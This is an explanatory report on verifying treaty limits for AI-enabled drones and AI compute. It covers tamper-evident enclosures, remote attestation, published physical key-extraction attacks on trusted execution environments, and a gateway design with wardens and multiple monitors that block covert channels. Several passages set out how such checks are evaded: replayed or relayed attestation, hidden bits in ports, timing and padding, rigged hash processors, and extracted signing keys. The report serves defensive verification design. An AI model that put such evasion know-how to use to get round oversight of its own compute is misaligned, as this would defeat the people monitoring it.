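A majority vote among 15 bits gives the correct value even if seven are wrong, whether heat or a drill changed them. The more noise the designer allows for, the more damage A can do without losing the key. *The Wiretap Channel* addresses this conflict with a model from communications theory in which an eavesdropper receives a noisier signal than the intended listener. The intact enclosure corresponds to the clearer signal and the drilled one to the noisier, and the designer needs a code that recovers the key only from the clearer signal. This is possible only if drilling causes more change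 than weather does.

### Radio waves inside a metal case

A mesh has to surround everything it protects, whereas a pair of antennas can fill a whole case with radio waves. Metal walls reflect the waves many times, so a new object in the case changes the signal at the receiving antenna. *Enclosure-PUF*, presented at the Chaos Communication Congress, describes an early demonstration of this method. Staat and colleagues wanted reproducible results, so they built a robot that pushes medical needles through pre-drilled holes.

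In an empty aluminum box, Staat and colleagues' system detected a needle only 0.1 millimeters thick once it had gone in 16 millimeters. They then tested the system on a running Dell server with fans, cables and changing temperatures. They first recorded the server in normal operation to find the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most, which they ignored during the test. For ten days, they switched the processors between idle and full load in cycles of about three hours while a robot inserted a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters deep at 117 positions.

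| Measuring equipment | Time per measurement | Positions where it detected the needle |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network analyzer | 0.25 seconds | 114 to 116 of 117 |
| Radio chips costing under $5 each | 0.7 seconds | 90 to 108 of 117 |

The cheap chips did very well, but the test left out 53 of the 170 positions in the server that the needle could reach, nearly all of them in a region the antennas barely covered. More antennas might fix that. The method is also insensitive near the walls, which presumably leaves the underside of the server's main circuit board exposed to tampering. All the needles were metal, and Staat and colleagues expect that tools that are harder to detect would need careful study.

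Staat and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that normal operation caused no false alarms in ten days, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every three or four days. A data center could send a technician each time, but for a drone on patrol, even one false alarm a month would be a problem because it would erase the evidence B relies on.

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe et al., 2023) extended the method to a room. It measured how radio waves scattered around the room and its contents, including a set of mirrors at random angles, to check from a distance that nothing had been disturbed. A and B could use something similar for a hall of stored drones. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel whose reflections can be changed on command.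 Setting the panel unpredictably makes it harder for an attacker to replay an old measurement.

Detecting a needle is only part of the job. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain that recent research on new measurements rarely discusses implementation errors or security architecture. For A's drone, the missing architecture includes the path from the sensor to B, because an alarm in A's hangar helps B only if A cannot suppress it.

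### Heat, vibration and batteries

A drone's capacitances and radio reflections change even if nobody tampers with it. Unlike a server in an air-conditioned room, a drone might spend the night at −20 °C and have a hot processor an hour later. Its motors shake every joint, and each landing can bend the casing slightly. The plastic also ages, so measurements of an unaltered drone taken several years apart can differ by more than any two taken on the same day.

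In the server test, processor temperatures varied by more than 20 °C. Staat and colleagues did not test the wider temperature range, humidity, vibration and shocks that a device would meet in the supply chain, and a drone in use would probably face harsher conditions. They suggest gradually updating the reference measurement to follow slow changes, but say the attacks this might allow need more study. A could try to alter the device in steps small enough to be mistaken for ageing.

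The monitor also needs its own battery, because A's technicians remove the drone's main battery to charge or ship it. Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have changed the monitoring equipment while it was off. A typical coin cell holds about 0.7 watt-hours, so it would last about seven hours if the radio monitor draws a tenth of a watt. Taking one 0.7-second measurement a minute would stretch this to about 25 days, but would leave almost a minute between measurements. A mesh that only detects a broken wire can use far less power, perhaps little enough for the cell to last years.

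When the battery runs out, an unaltered drone looks like an altered one. bunnie studios warns that false triggers can erase battery-backed keys, so it recommends them for short-lived communications rather than long-term storage. PUF enclosures avoid this problem, so they are better suited to a drone that may sit in a crate for two years, but they have to tolerate the temperature changes without needing excessive error correction.

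### A chip with a supervisor in the same box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would place each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with the separate guarantee processor described earlier. The guarantee processor would observe what happens inside the enclosure, and all data and instructions would pass through it on their way in or out. It could then sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation" without disclosing the exact amount.

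If someone attacks the enclosure, a self-contained circuit would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The proposal keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The owner could use the system only to prove claims, or several states could jointly set rules for it to enforce. In one version, the guarantee processor stops the AI chip unless it receives an approved update every three months. A might accept that for a civilian data center, but on armed drones it would let B ground the fleet by withholding approval. Only the version without enforcement therefore seems realistic for A and B.

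Aarne and Petrie expect that rivals may need to design the enclosure's physical defenses together, because these are harder to check mathematically than software or a processor's logic. If rivals can't cooperate, they could put one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. An attacker would then have to get through both, including the one its own side did not design. Aarne and Petrie hope that this duplication might raise the overhead only from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost. On a drone, the extra weight would also matter.

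Cooling is also difficult in the original application. According to Petrie and Aarne, an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts, and the heat has to escape from an enclosure that keeps tools out. They suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. Drone modules produce much less heat, but openings for air also let in dust and moisture.

None of this is ready for use. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says that flexHEGs are not ready for deployment and that no projects were active at the time of writing. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* separately offered between $2 million and $10 million for work that includes retrofittable enclosures and attempts to break them. The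 startup TamperSec is developing physical defenses for AI hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues cite the company's own website (Happel, 2026) rather than an independent test.

Petrie and colleagues call the use of flexHEGs in drones more speculative and consider it very difficult to prevent anyone from swapping out the chip in a conflict. An intact enclosure shows only that nobody has opened it. A could unplug the whole module, leave it on a shelf signing accurate reports, and fit another computer to the drone. The same substitution works against a sealed release controller, so either the protected volume would have to include the latch and its wires, or B would have to check regularly that the module is still in place.

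### Keeping track of a drone

A chain of custody is a record of who has held an object since its last inspection, supported by evidence that nobody else had access. Nuclear inspectors need one for their own instruments. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), New START required inspectors who brought their own verification equipment to send it to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and kept it in a facility the host controlled between uses. A chain of custody would be harder to maintain for A's drones, which would be in A's possession almost all the time, than for these instruments, which are few and which the inspectors see at every visit.

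An exit check could link B's records to the drones that leave a base. Inspectors at the gate would compare the serial number, photographs and glitter seals with the records. They would then send the release module a new random number and check the signature it returns, since a recorded response to an earlier number would not match. They would repeat these checks when the drone returned. American inspectors could monitor the gates at Votkinsk because missiles left on railcars, but a small drone could bypass the gate by leaving in a backpack or flying over the fence.

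Reinspection depends heavily on seals. Suppose A can remove a forbidden wire in two hours, and B has to give a day's notice because the drone may be hundreds of kilometers away. Without seals, A can restore the original wiring before B arrives, and B will find a compliant drone. A good seal would still show that the drone had been opened, even after A removed the wire. Random selection lets B cover a fleet with fewer visits, within the limits of sampling already described.

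### When the reports stop

Between inspections, B wants confirmation that the enclosure is still intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each AI chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one doesn't arrive on time. This is sensible in a data center, where the chips have power and a network connection and an inspector can walk to the right rack.

Suppose each of A's 100 drones sends a signed signal once an hour, and hills, jamming or empty batteries stop 5 percent of the signals from reaching B. B then misses 120 of 2,400 signals a day. It can't investigate them all, so it might react only after a drone has been silent for six hours. That gives A six hours to alter any drone in a workshop. Missed signals also tend to come in long runs, because a drone behind a hill or stored without its battery misses every signal until it moves or its battery is replaced.

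A also has good reasons to switch the signal off. Each transmission may help an enemy locate the drone, and B could learn from a complete record how many drones A has and when they are active. A could collect the signals and pass them on a day later, which would hide the drone's current position but delay any warning by a day. In a war A would probably stop sending them, and B could not infer from their absence that A had altered anything.

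Repairs complicate verification even in peacetime. If 20 of 1,000 drones need work inside the sealed area each month, B has to watch 20 repairs or inspect 20 drones again. Replacing the whole module would be quicker, but A would then need a stock of certified spares, which B would also have to track. If inspectors can't come in time, A will want to repair and fly the drones anyway, and B couldn't tell from the outside whether a seal was broken for a legitimate repair or a forbidden change.

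Some drones never return. If A reports 200 losses in a month but has secretly kept ten of those drones for conversion, B sees 200 missing serial numbers and can't tell from them which ten drones A kept. Wreckage may confirm some of the real losses, but nobody will find every crash site. One-way attack drones are lost by design, so B's last chance to check them is before launch.

Custody works much better for drones in storage. A and B could put 900 of the 1,000 into sealed crates in a monitored hall with steady power and temperature, and leave 100 out for training. B would not need to open the crates or receive signals from drones in flight, and could concentrate its inspections on the other 100. If A broke the seals to convert the stored drones, and each took two hours, 50 technicians would need 36 hours. B would have that much warning if the hall's alarm reached it despite any attempt by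 A to block it.

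## Proving which software and AI model a device runs

B can conclude from an unbroken seal that nobody has opened a drone, but A can load a different AI model through the service socket without opening it. To find out what the drone runs, B needs evidence from the drone's own electronics, which belong to A. The standard method is remote attestation, in which the device signs a report on its software.

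### A random number and a signed answer

Suppose B wants to check drone 417. B first sends it a new random number, called the challenge. As *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, the challenge prevents replay. Without it, A could record an honest report, change the software and then send B the recording.

The drone's part of the work began when someone switched it on. The first code to run is in read-only memory, which software cannot overwrite. Before starting the next program, this code computes the program's hash. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on through the operating system to the file that holds the AI model. Engineers call this measured boot. The chip adds each hash *h* to a register *R* by computing

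*R*(new) = H(*R*(old), *h*).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If A loads a forbidden model, *R* will differ from the approved value. The forbidden software can't change *R* to match, because it would have to find an input that happens to produce that value.

The chip then uses its private key to sign the challenge and *R* together. B checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the report contains B's random number, and compares *R* with the approved value. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 10-megabyte vision model adds 0.02 seconds to the drone's startup time, and hashing 2 gigabytes adds four seconds.

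If the values match, the drone loaded exactly the files that B approved. A match does not show that those files are harmless, so someone has to examine them first, including A's flight software. A will not want to hand them over. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to attest properties of a proprietary program without disclosing it, which is closer to what A and B need than a hash alone.

B also has to know whose signature it is checking. Usually the chip's manufacturer certifies that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. A government could press the manufacturer to certify a key that doesn't, so A and B would do better to record each drone's public key at a joint inspection.

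B still can't tell from a valid signature where the signing chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with encrypted connections. A client can verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. If B checked only for a genuine chip with approved software, A could forward every challenge to one compliant drone in a hangar, which would answer for the whole fleet. Recording each drone's key prevents that, but A could still leave a drone's genuine module on a shelf to answer challenges. An inspector standing beside the drone,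 with its radio links blocked, would have much better evidence.

### What was loaded and what was executed

Much of the detailed research on small devices concerns microcontrollers, cheap single-chip computers of the kind that could run the release circuit. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) presented VRASED in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*. They believe it was the first attestation design with a formal proof of security. The attestation program sits in read-only memory, and a small circuit monitors the processor's signals. If any other program tries to read the secret key, or if anything interrupts the attestation, the circuit resets the device before the next instruction runs.

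The proof revealed a mistake in an earlier design, SMART, which relied on the processor switching off interrupts instantly. An attacker could have obtained the key in the brief delay before they were off. VRASED added 6.3 percent more logic cells to a Texas Instruments microcontroller design, which the team ran on a programmable chip. Checking 4 kilobytes of memory took 0.45 seconds. At that rate, checking a 10-megabyte vision model would take about 18 minutes, and this type of microcontroller can address only 64 kilobytes. VRASED is therefore a candidate for A's release controller but not for its AI processor.

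Because the device and the checker share the same secret key, B could forge a report from A's drone, and a third country couldn't tell whether A had cheated or B had made up the evidence. A digital signature avoids this because only the device holds the private key.

VRASED establishes what was in memory at the moment of the check, but not that the device ever ran that code. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) added proof of execution with a design now known as APEX. A circuit controls a bit that no software can write. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), the bit becomes 1 only under strict conditions, for example that no other software alters the data memory while the code runs. The attestation then covers the code, its output and the bit,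 so B can confirm that the approved program ran to the end and produced this result. For the release controller, the result could be "signature valid, latch opened".

An approved program can still misbehave if it contains a bug, even though its hash matches the approved value. A malformed message might make it skip the signature check and jump to the instruction that opens the latch. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX by default gives no protection against such attacks. Outsiders usually carry them out, but A wrote the program and could leave the bug there on purpose.

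Control-flow attestation addresses this by recording the path that the program took through its code. B then has to decide whether that path was legitimate, and a program with only 30 independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion possible paths. Recording also takes time and storage. In the auditing version that *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) tries to speed up, a device whose log storage is full has to send the log to the checker before it can record more. A would probably not accept a weapon that pauses during an attack to report to B. Most designs have also needed custom hardware, though *RunPBA* (2025) uses features of off-the-shelf processors.

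For larger devices, *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) says that today's mobile and edge platforms can attest to software when it loads but offer little attestation once it is running. The team's design also checks software as it runs, and they have tried it on protected video decryption and on measuring the path a program takes through its code.

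*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to a drone's vision system. It uses a commercial development board whose processor has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that ordinary software can't read or change. The board photographs an object, classifies it with a neural network, and produces evidence that the intended model processed a real camera image and gave this answer. The checker doesn't see the image or the model. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, which implies that the whole task took about 1.2 seconds. A drone that examines 30 images a second would need a processor about 36 times as fast.

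Kiri and colleagues assume that the company providing the model is trustworthy and that the danger comes from whoever holds the device. In the agreement between A and B, the same state provides the model, writes the software and holds the device, so B would have to approve both the inference program and the model before it could rely much on the evidence.

| Design | What B can confirm | What exists | What remains open |
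|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | Approved code was in memory during the check | Formally verified prototype on a programmable chip | Whether the code ever ran |
| APEX | Approved code ran to the end and gave this output | Formally verified prototype on a programmable chip | Whether a bug diverted the program |
| Control-flow attestation | Which path the program took | Prototypes, mostly with custom hardware | Which of the many possible paths are legitimate |
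| VECODI | The intended model classified a real camera image | Prototype on a commercial board | What else the device computed |

The last entry is a problem for every kind of execution evidence. Proof that the approved model ran at noon doesn't rule out that a forbidden model ran a second later. To know that the drone runs nothing else, B needs either a chip that refuses unapproved software or evidence that covers every processor in the drone at every moment of operation.

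### Between one check and the next

A check shows only what a drone is running at the moment of the check. After a drone passes at 9:00, its operator can load a forbidden model at 9:05, fly a mission, restore the approved model at 9:50 and pass the next check at 10:00. Computer scientists call this problem "time of check to time of use".

Random timing helps B. Suppose A runs forbidden software for one hour a day, and B sends one challenge a day at a random moment. The chance of catching A is 1/24, or about 4 percent, on any given day, but over 30 days it rises to

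1 − (23/24)^30 ≈ 72 percent.

This works only if the drone has to answer immediately. If A can restart it with the approved software in 20 seconds, B needs an answer in under 20 seconds, which is unrealistic over a radio link interrupted by hills and jamming. A restart counter in the signed report would at least reveal the extra restart.

The change may also be made openly. Military software needs regular updates to fix security flaws or to teach the model to recognize a new type of camouflage, and after each update the approved value no longer matches the software on the drone. This is the software update problem described earlier. A ban on secret changes does not solve it, because B still has to approve each legitimate update.

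*CASU* (2022) shows how a small device can install only approved updates. The device uses VRASED to compute a check value over the new software, and installs the update only if the value matches an authorization sent with the request. The design assumes that the device and the authority behind the updates are on the same side, so A and B would have to decide whose authorization the device requires. If A's is enough, B gains nothing. If B's is also required, B can leave a known security flaw open in A's weapons by delaying its authorization.

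Even honest reviewers could fall behind. If A produces a new version every two weeks and B's experts need three weeks to review each one, B will have approved about 17 of 26 versions after a year. B could instead let A install any update immediately, provided that the device permanently records the update's hash and A submits the same version for review within, say, a month. B would then learn of a violation only after the forbidden software had been in use, but A could fix a flaw the same day.

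### Loading the model in front of both sides

In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues outline a procedure that would let B check the model repeatedly without ever seeing it. The procedure begins after the two sides have established that a model *M* is compliant and recorded its fingerprint, H(*M*).

A brings the drone to a facility that both sides have inspected. Technicians load the model while the equipment confirms that the model has the expected fingerprint. The drone then encrypts the model with its own secret key *k*, which could come from a physical unclonable function in a mesh around the electronics. Only the encrypted file *E* = Enc(*k*, *M*) remains in the drone's memory. The hardware also produces a fingerprint of that file, H(*E*), which B takes home.

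B needs to witness the loading because B cannot tell from the encrypted file's fingerprint, H(*E*), alone which model the file contains. Every drone has a different key, so the same model produces a different encrypted file in each one. For 1,000 drones, B would hold one fingerprint of the model and 1,000 fingerprints of encrypted files, and only the witnessed loading connects them. At a later inspection, B checks that the encrypted file still has the recorded fingerprint, so the model never has to be decrypted in front of an inspector.

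The same comparison could work on wreckage. If a drone crashes on B's territory and its memory survives, B's engineers can hash the encrypted model file and look up the hash. B could then check even drones that A never meant to present for inspection. Harack and colleagues intend the key to disappear when the drone is damaged or loses power, so B couldn't decrypt the model and steal it.

A crash may destroy part of the memory, however, and a hash of the whole file can't be checked if any of the file is missing. The drone could hash the file in blocks. A 2-gigabyte file has 2,000 blocks of one megabyte, and their hashes would take up only 64 kilobytes. If 1,200 blocks survive, B can check each of them. Any surviving block would reveal that the whole model had been replaced, but a change confined to one block would have a 40 percent chance of being lost in the crash.

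Finding the approved file also doesn't prove that the drone used it. A could leave the file in memory as a decoy and run another model from a second chip. B would therefore have to account for all the memory in the wreck and treat unexplained encrypted data as a possible violation.

Apart from the missing technology, the procedure requires a lot of handling. If loading takes 20 minutes and the facility has ten stations, 1,000 drones need about 33 hours, plus transport from their bases. A would have to repeat this for every update. Harack and colleagues also expect later checks to require physical access to the drone on neutral ground. A could probably manage that twice a year for a small fleet in peacetime, but not every two weeks.

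### Licenses and permanent binding

Licenses would make updates easier. In what Harack and colleagues call greenlighting, the drone's chip runs only models it has a license for. A shows B that the licensed model is compliant and that the license belongs to the chip in the declared drone. For a new model, A needs a new license, which could arrive as a short file, without a trip to the facility. But reliable licensing systems for chips do not exist yet, and the two sides would have to agree on who issues the licenses. If B has a say, it can refuse a license in a crisis. If the licenses never expire, B can't withdraw one after its experts discover that an approved model has a hidden function.

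Harack and colleagues also describe permanently pairing a model with a device, so that neither could be used with any other. A and B could begin by each encrypting the model before its evaluation, so that neither party could copy it alone. They would then install it in a facility that both had checked, which would also let them confirm that no other copies had left the room. B would gain the most, since it wouldn't have to worry about approved drones being given other jobs or approved models being used in undeclared drones.

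The drawback is that A could never update the drone, which Harack and colleagues call a major technical and political issue. If a flaw let B's hackers disrupt the drone, A could never patch it. A could instead replace the whole computing module, but at $500 a module, each update would cost $500,000 for 1,000 drones. The money may be a smaller problem than the replacement process, because B would want to see the old modules destroyed and both sides would have to load the new ones together.

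Permanent binding does more harm the longer A keeps its drones. A one-way attack drone that A fires within weeks of making it hardly needs updates, since the next batch can carry a newer model. The same drone in a ten-year stockpile would eventually be looking for vehicles that the enemy no longer uses. Permanent binding therefore seems least harmful for drones that A uses up quickly, but these also leave the least time for joint loading.

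### Keys extracted from commercial processors

Signed reports, licenses and encrypted models all depend on A being unable to get secrets out of the chip. VRASED's proof doesn't cover extraction by physical attack, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues left to standard tamper-resistance techniques. VECODI also excludes physical attacks. Research since 2025 on commercial processors suggests that this exclusion matters.

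Server processors from Intel and AMD contain trusted execution environments, which are supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud company that owns the computer. In 2025, two university teams separately published physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on Intel's version, SGX. Intel accepted that both could be used against SGX-protected assets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. It said that the attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offered, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It also said that an optional setting on newer chips gives some additional protection against Battering RAM.

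Both attacks targeted an older generation of server hardware. In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their work to current processors under the name TEE.fail. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because AMD does not claim that its technology, SEV-SNP, resists physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had given the same answer to an earlier physical attack. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could also break the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's protected computing on those chips relies on the Intel and AMD technologies as its trust anchor.

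| Research | Products affected | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Outside the protection offered |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia AI chip attestation | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| Flaw in AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Several generations of AMD EPYC, including embedded versions | Outside the threat model, but AMD supplied fixes |
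| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run arbitrary code on the processor that enforces the protection. AMD considered the flaw out of scope but fixed it anyway, which was possible because the fault was in software. A simple software patch is not feasible for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Researchers used DDRop to take full control of systems protected by Intel TDX and forge their attestation, but its effect on AMD's technology was more limited.

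These are server chips, and the results don't show that anyone can extract the key from a drone module or a purpose-built release controller. However, TechRadar's *Smartphones were never designed to be vaults* reports that a team at Ledger, which sells dedicated devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, extracted root cryptographic keys from a switched-off Android phone. The flaw affected phones that combine MediaTek processors with Trustonic's trusted execution environment, about a quarter of all Android phones. MediaTek sent fixes to phone makers in January 2026, two months before the public disclosure. Ledger has a commercial interest in finding such flaws, and the report concerns keys that protect stored data, not attestation keys. But the phone, like a drone, was a mass-produced device that its holder could take to a laboratory.

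### When the suspect owns the chip

The vendors' position is defensible for their usual customers. A cloud company guards its servers, employs people who could report misconduct, and would lose its business if caught stealing customers' data. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that platform owners demonstrate which machines they control. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protected areas are supposed to withstand.

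The argument hardly matters for A and B, because Intel's advice relies on the platform owner, and here the owner is A, the party under suspicion. A employs both the guards and the engineers who would carry out the attack. It can practice on as many identical chips as it can buy, take months over each one, and try again when it fails. University and company researchers developed the published attacks, so a state laboratory should be able to do at least as well.

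A successful extraction also gives B no warning. Opening a sealed module risks leaving a trace that an inspector can find, but once A has the key, the reports keep arriving on time with valid signatures, so B has no reason to inspect anything. The extent of the damage depends on how the keys are assigned. If each of 1,000 drones has its own key and extracting one takes a technician a week, extracting them all would take one technician about 20 years, or 50 technicians 20 weeks. If all the drones share a key, or if A obtains the key that certifies the others, a week might be enough.

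Key extraction could hurt A too. If B captures an intact drone and extracts its key, B can forge a signed report that the drone ran a forbidden model. A would deny the report whether it was forged or genuine, and other countries couldn't tell which it was from the signature. Once both sides know that keys can be extracted, signed evidence loses much of its value in a public dispute.

The keys are still useful. If the chip is inside a good tamper-evident enclosure, A would have to defeat the enclosure before attacking the chip, and B could look for damage at its next visit. Attestation would then reduce the number of visits B needs, and it would catch carelessness, unauthorized changes by A's own units and any cheating that takes little effort. Attestation alone can't support an agreement against a state willing to spend months attacking one chip.

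### Evidence that does not depend on a key

In 2021 Mittelsteadt suggested several ways to confirm that a system stays compliant after its inspection. The simplest is for inspectors to hash the approved code and hash it again on a later visit. He also imagined a "hashing device" in the drone that would broadcast the hash from time to time. He rightly considered the risk of someone breaking the hash function very small, but A could cheat more easily by storing the approved hash and broadcasting it whatever the drone is running. To prevent this, the device would need a fresh challenge, a protected key and its own access to the memory, which would make it another form of remote attestation with the same weakness.

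Mittelsteadt also suggests scrambling the code so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Inspectors could keep a copy and compare it with the drone's code later. He reported that the best scrambling techniques of the time took only about a day to undo. Even perfect scrambling would leave B with a working copy of A's vision model, and B could test camouflage on it until it found some that fooled the model. A hash allows the same comparison without giving B a copy of the model.

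His most original proposal uses Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they process code. A sensor on the drone would learn the approved software's radiation patterns and send a signal when it detected an unfamiliar one. It would need no access to the code and no key inside A's processor. Mittelsteadt cites research, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that detected injected malware this way more than 99 percent of the time, but the sensor itself is theoretical.

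Malware is fairly easy to detect because it adds new instructions to a program. A retrained vision model may be much harder to detect. If A keeps the network's structure and changes only its parameters, the processor performs the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers, and its emissions could differ very little. Mittelsteadt calls for more study of machine-learning models and lists aging chips, power lines and radar jammers as sources of error. If the sensor makes one comparison a second and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 comparisons, 100 drones each flying an hour a day would give B 36 false alarms daily.

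Harack and colleagues call the method very speculative, and especially doubt whether it would work on weapons when a state is trying to deceive the sensor. A could shield its processor or add a transmitter that imitates the approved pattern. Intercepted emissions can also reveal a system's functions and even parts of its code, so B could use a sensor mounted on A's weapon to spy on it.

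## Monitoring a communication channel without a jointly trusted processor

Seals and attestation provide evidence about the drone itself, but they wouldn't show whether a person or a program on A's network gave the order to fire. B needs a record of what passes through the gateway to determine that, but A won't let a rival copy its military traffic.

A channel monitor would sit on the link and compute a hash for each group of messages. A would keep the messages, and B would receive only the hashes. Suppose the gateway handles 10,000 messages in a day and the monitor computes one hash for every 100. B then holds 100 hashes, or 3,200 bytes in all. If B asks about the 37th hash a month later, A has to produce messages 3,601 to 3,700, unchanged and in order, at a facility where equipment checks them without showing them to B.

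A doesn't know which strings B will ask about, so it has to keep a true record of everything. But this works only if the monitor hashes the real traffic and sends nothing else.

### One monitor, two or three

The obvious solution, a single monitor that both sides trust, would be hard to build. It would need both authentication and certification, which nuclear researchers have struggled to provide even for much slower instruments. It would also need a modern chip to keep up with a gigabit link, and such chips are far harder to inspect.

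A and B could instead each supply a monitor and feed both the same traffic. Neither side has to understand how the other's monitor works, because the traffic has only one correct hash. If A's monitor computes a hash from invented messages, it won't match B's. If B's monitor sends anything other than the correct hash, A will notice, because A has computed the correct hash too.

Hashes can differ because of receiver errors as well as cheating, which makes a mismatch hard to interpret. Suppose each monitor's receiver misreads one bit in a trillion. At 200 megabits a second, that is about 17 errors a day per monitor. If one monitor discards a damaged packet that the other receives intact, their hashes will differ. A state that cheats could claim that one of these errors caused its mismatch.

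*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the attribution problem. It warns that an agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every bug as a violation. It proposes that the two sides first test the system to learn which false alarms are normal, and agree in advance how much each must disclose when a mismatch occurs. They would also have to limit the number of faults, because B's equipment could deliberately produce a wrong result to send B one bit of information.

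A third monitor, from a neutral country, would help to identify the faulty one. If two of the three hashes agree, the monitor that produced the other is suspect. This isn't proof, because two monitors may share a flaw or two of the countries may be colluding. Cankaya recommends at least three separately sourced computers for the facility that examines the revealed records, where the software is more complicated than in a monitor. These computers would have to share as little hardware and code as possible. On a military link, however, a neutral monitor would be one more foreign device with access to A's traffic.

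| Arrangement | What each side has to trust | What happens if a monitor is rigged |
|---|---|---|
| One shared monitor | The whole device | The cheating may go unnoticed |
| Two monitors | Its own monitor | The hashes differ, but they don't show which monitor is at fault |
| Three monitors | Its own monitor, and the neutral one when the other two disagree | The majority points to a likely culprit |

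### Following a packet through the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues use separate processors in their detailed design specification for the Secure Gateway Device, which would monitor all traffic between an AI data center and the outside world. They ran a software simulation but had not built the device.

Networks split messages into packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and a header with addresses and other delivery information. A customer's question to an AI model arrives at the data center encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data center decrypts it. The Secure Gateway Device sits directly behind this server, so it handles readable text. The model's answer passes back through the device before the server encrypts it.

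The answer first reaches an active warden, which intercepts traffic and rewrites the parts that a sender could use for hidden messages. A computer that opens a connection can choose its port, a number that identifies the connection, from roughly 28,000 possibilities. If the operator used port 40,000 to mean 0 and port 40,001 to mean 1, each connection would carry a hidden bit. The warden therefore randomizes the port and the number from which the connection starts counting its data, and it sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too.

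A hash processor that B relies on then hashes the payloads of an agreed number of packets. The hash excludes the headers, so the warden can clean them before or after this step.

The hashes pass through a re-timer that A controls before they reach B, because a rigged hash processor could send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing or in small variations of its laser light. In Cankaya's description, the re-timer converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light, which removes any hidden variation in the original beam. It can also send the hashes in batches or at random times.

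A could now alter the hashes, so the design uses passive optical splitters to let B check the re-timer. In the simplest kind, a manufacturer fuses two glass fibers so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. The splitter has no processor or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. One splitter returns a copy of the re-timer's output to B's hash processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. Another gives A a copy of everything that goes to B. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop A from using that connection to interfere with B's line.

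A recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy. If B's processor had sent anything else along this fiber, A would find it. The device doesn't send the time, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a message. Instead, each side notes when each hash arrives.

### Random numbers that neither side can choose

Whoever chose the warden's random numbers could use them to send a message. A fixed rule for choosing them would prevent this, but an attacker who can predict a connection's starting number may be able to hijack the connection. The two sides therefore produce the numbers together with a coin-flip protocol, which works like the joint draw of inspection units described earlier. With numbers of only four bits, the steps are:

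1. A's generator picks 1011 and B's picks 0110, and each keeps its number secret.
2. Each generator sends the other a cryptographic commitment to its number.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, each generator reveals its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
4. Both generators compare the two numbers bit by bit and write 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101.

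Suppose A wants the result to be 0000. It would have to pick the same number as B, but it has to commit to its number before it learns B's. Its chance of success is 1 in 16, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for a real 32-bit starting number. B has the same problem, so the result is unpredictable as long as one generator picks at random.

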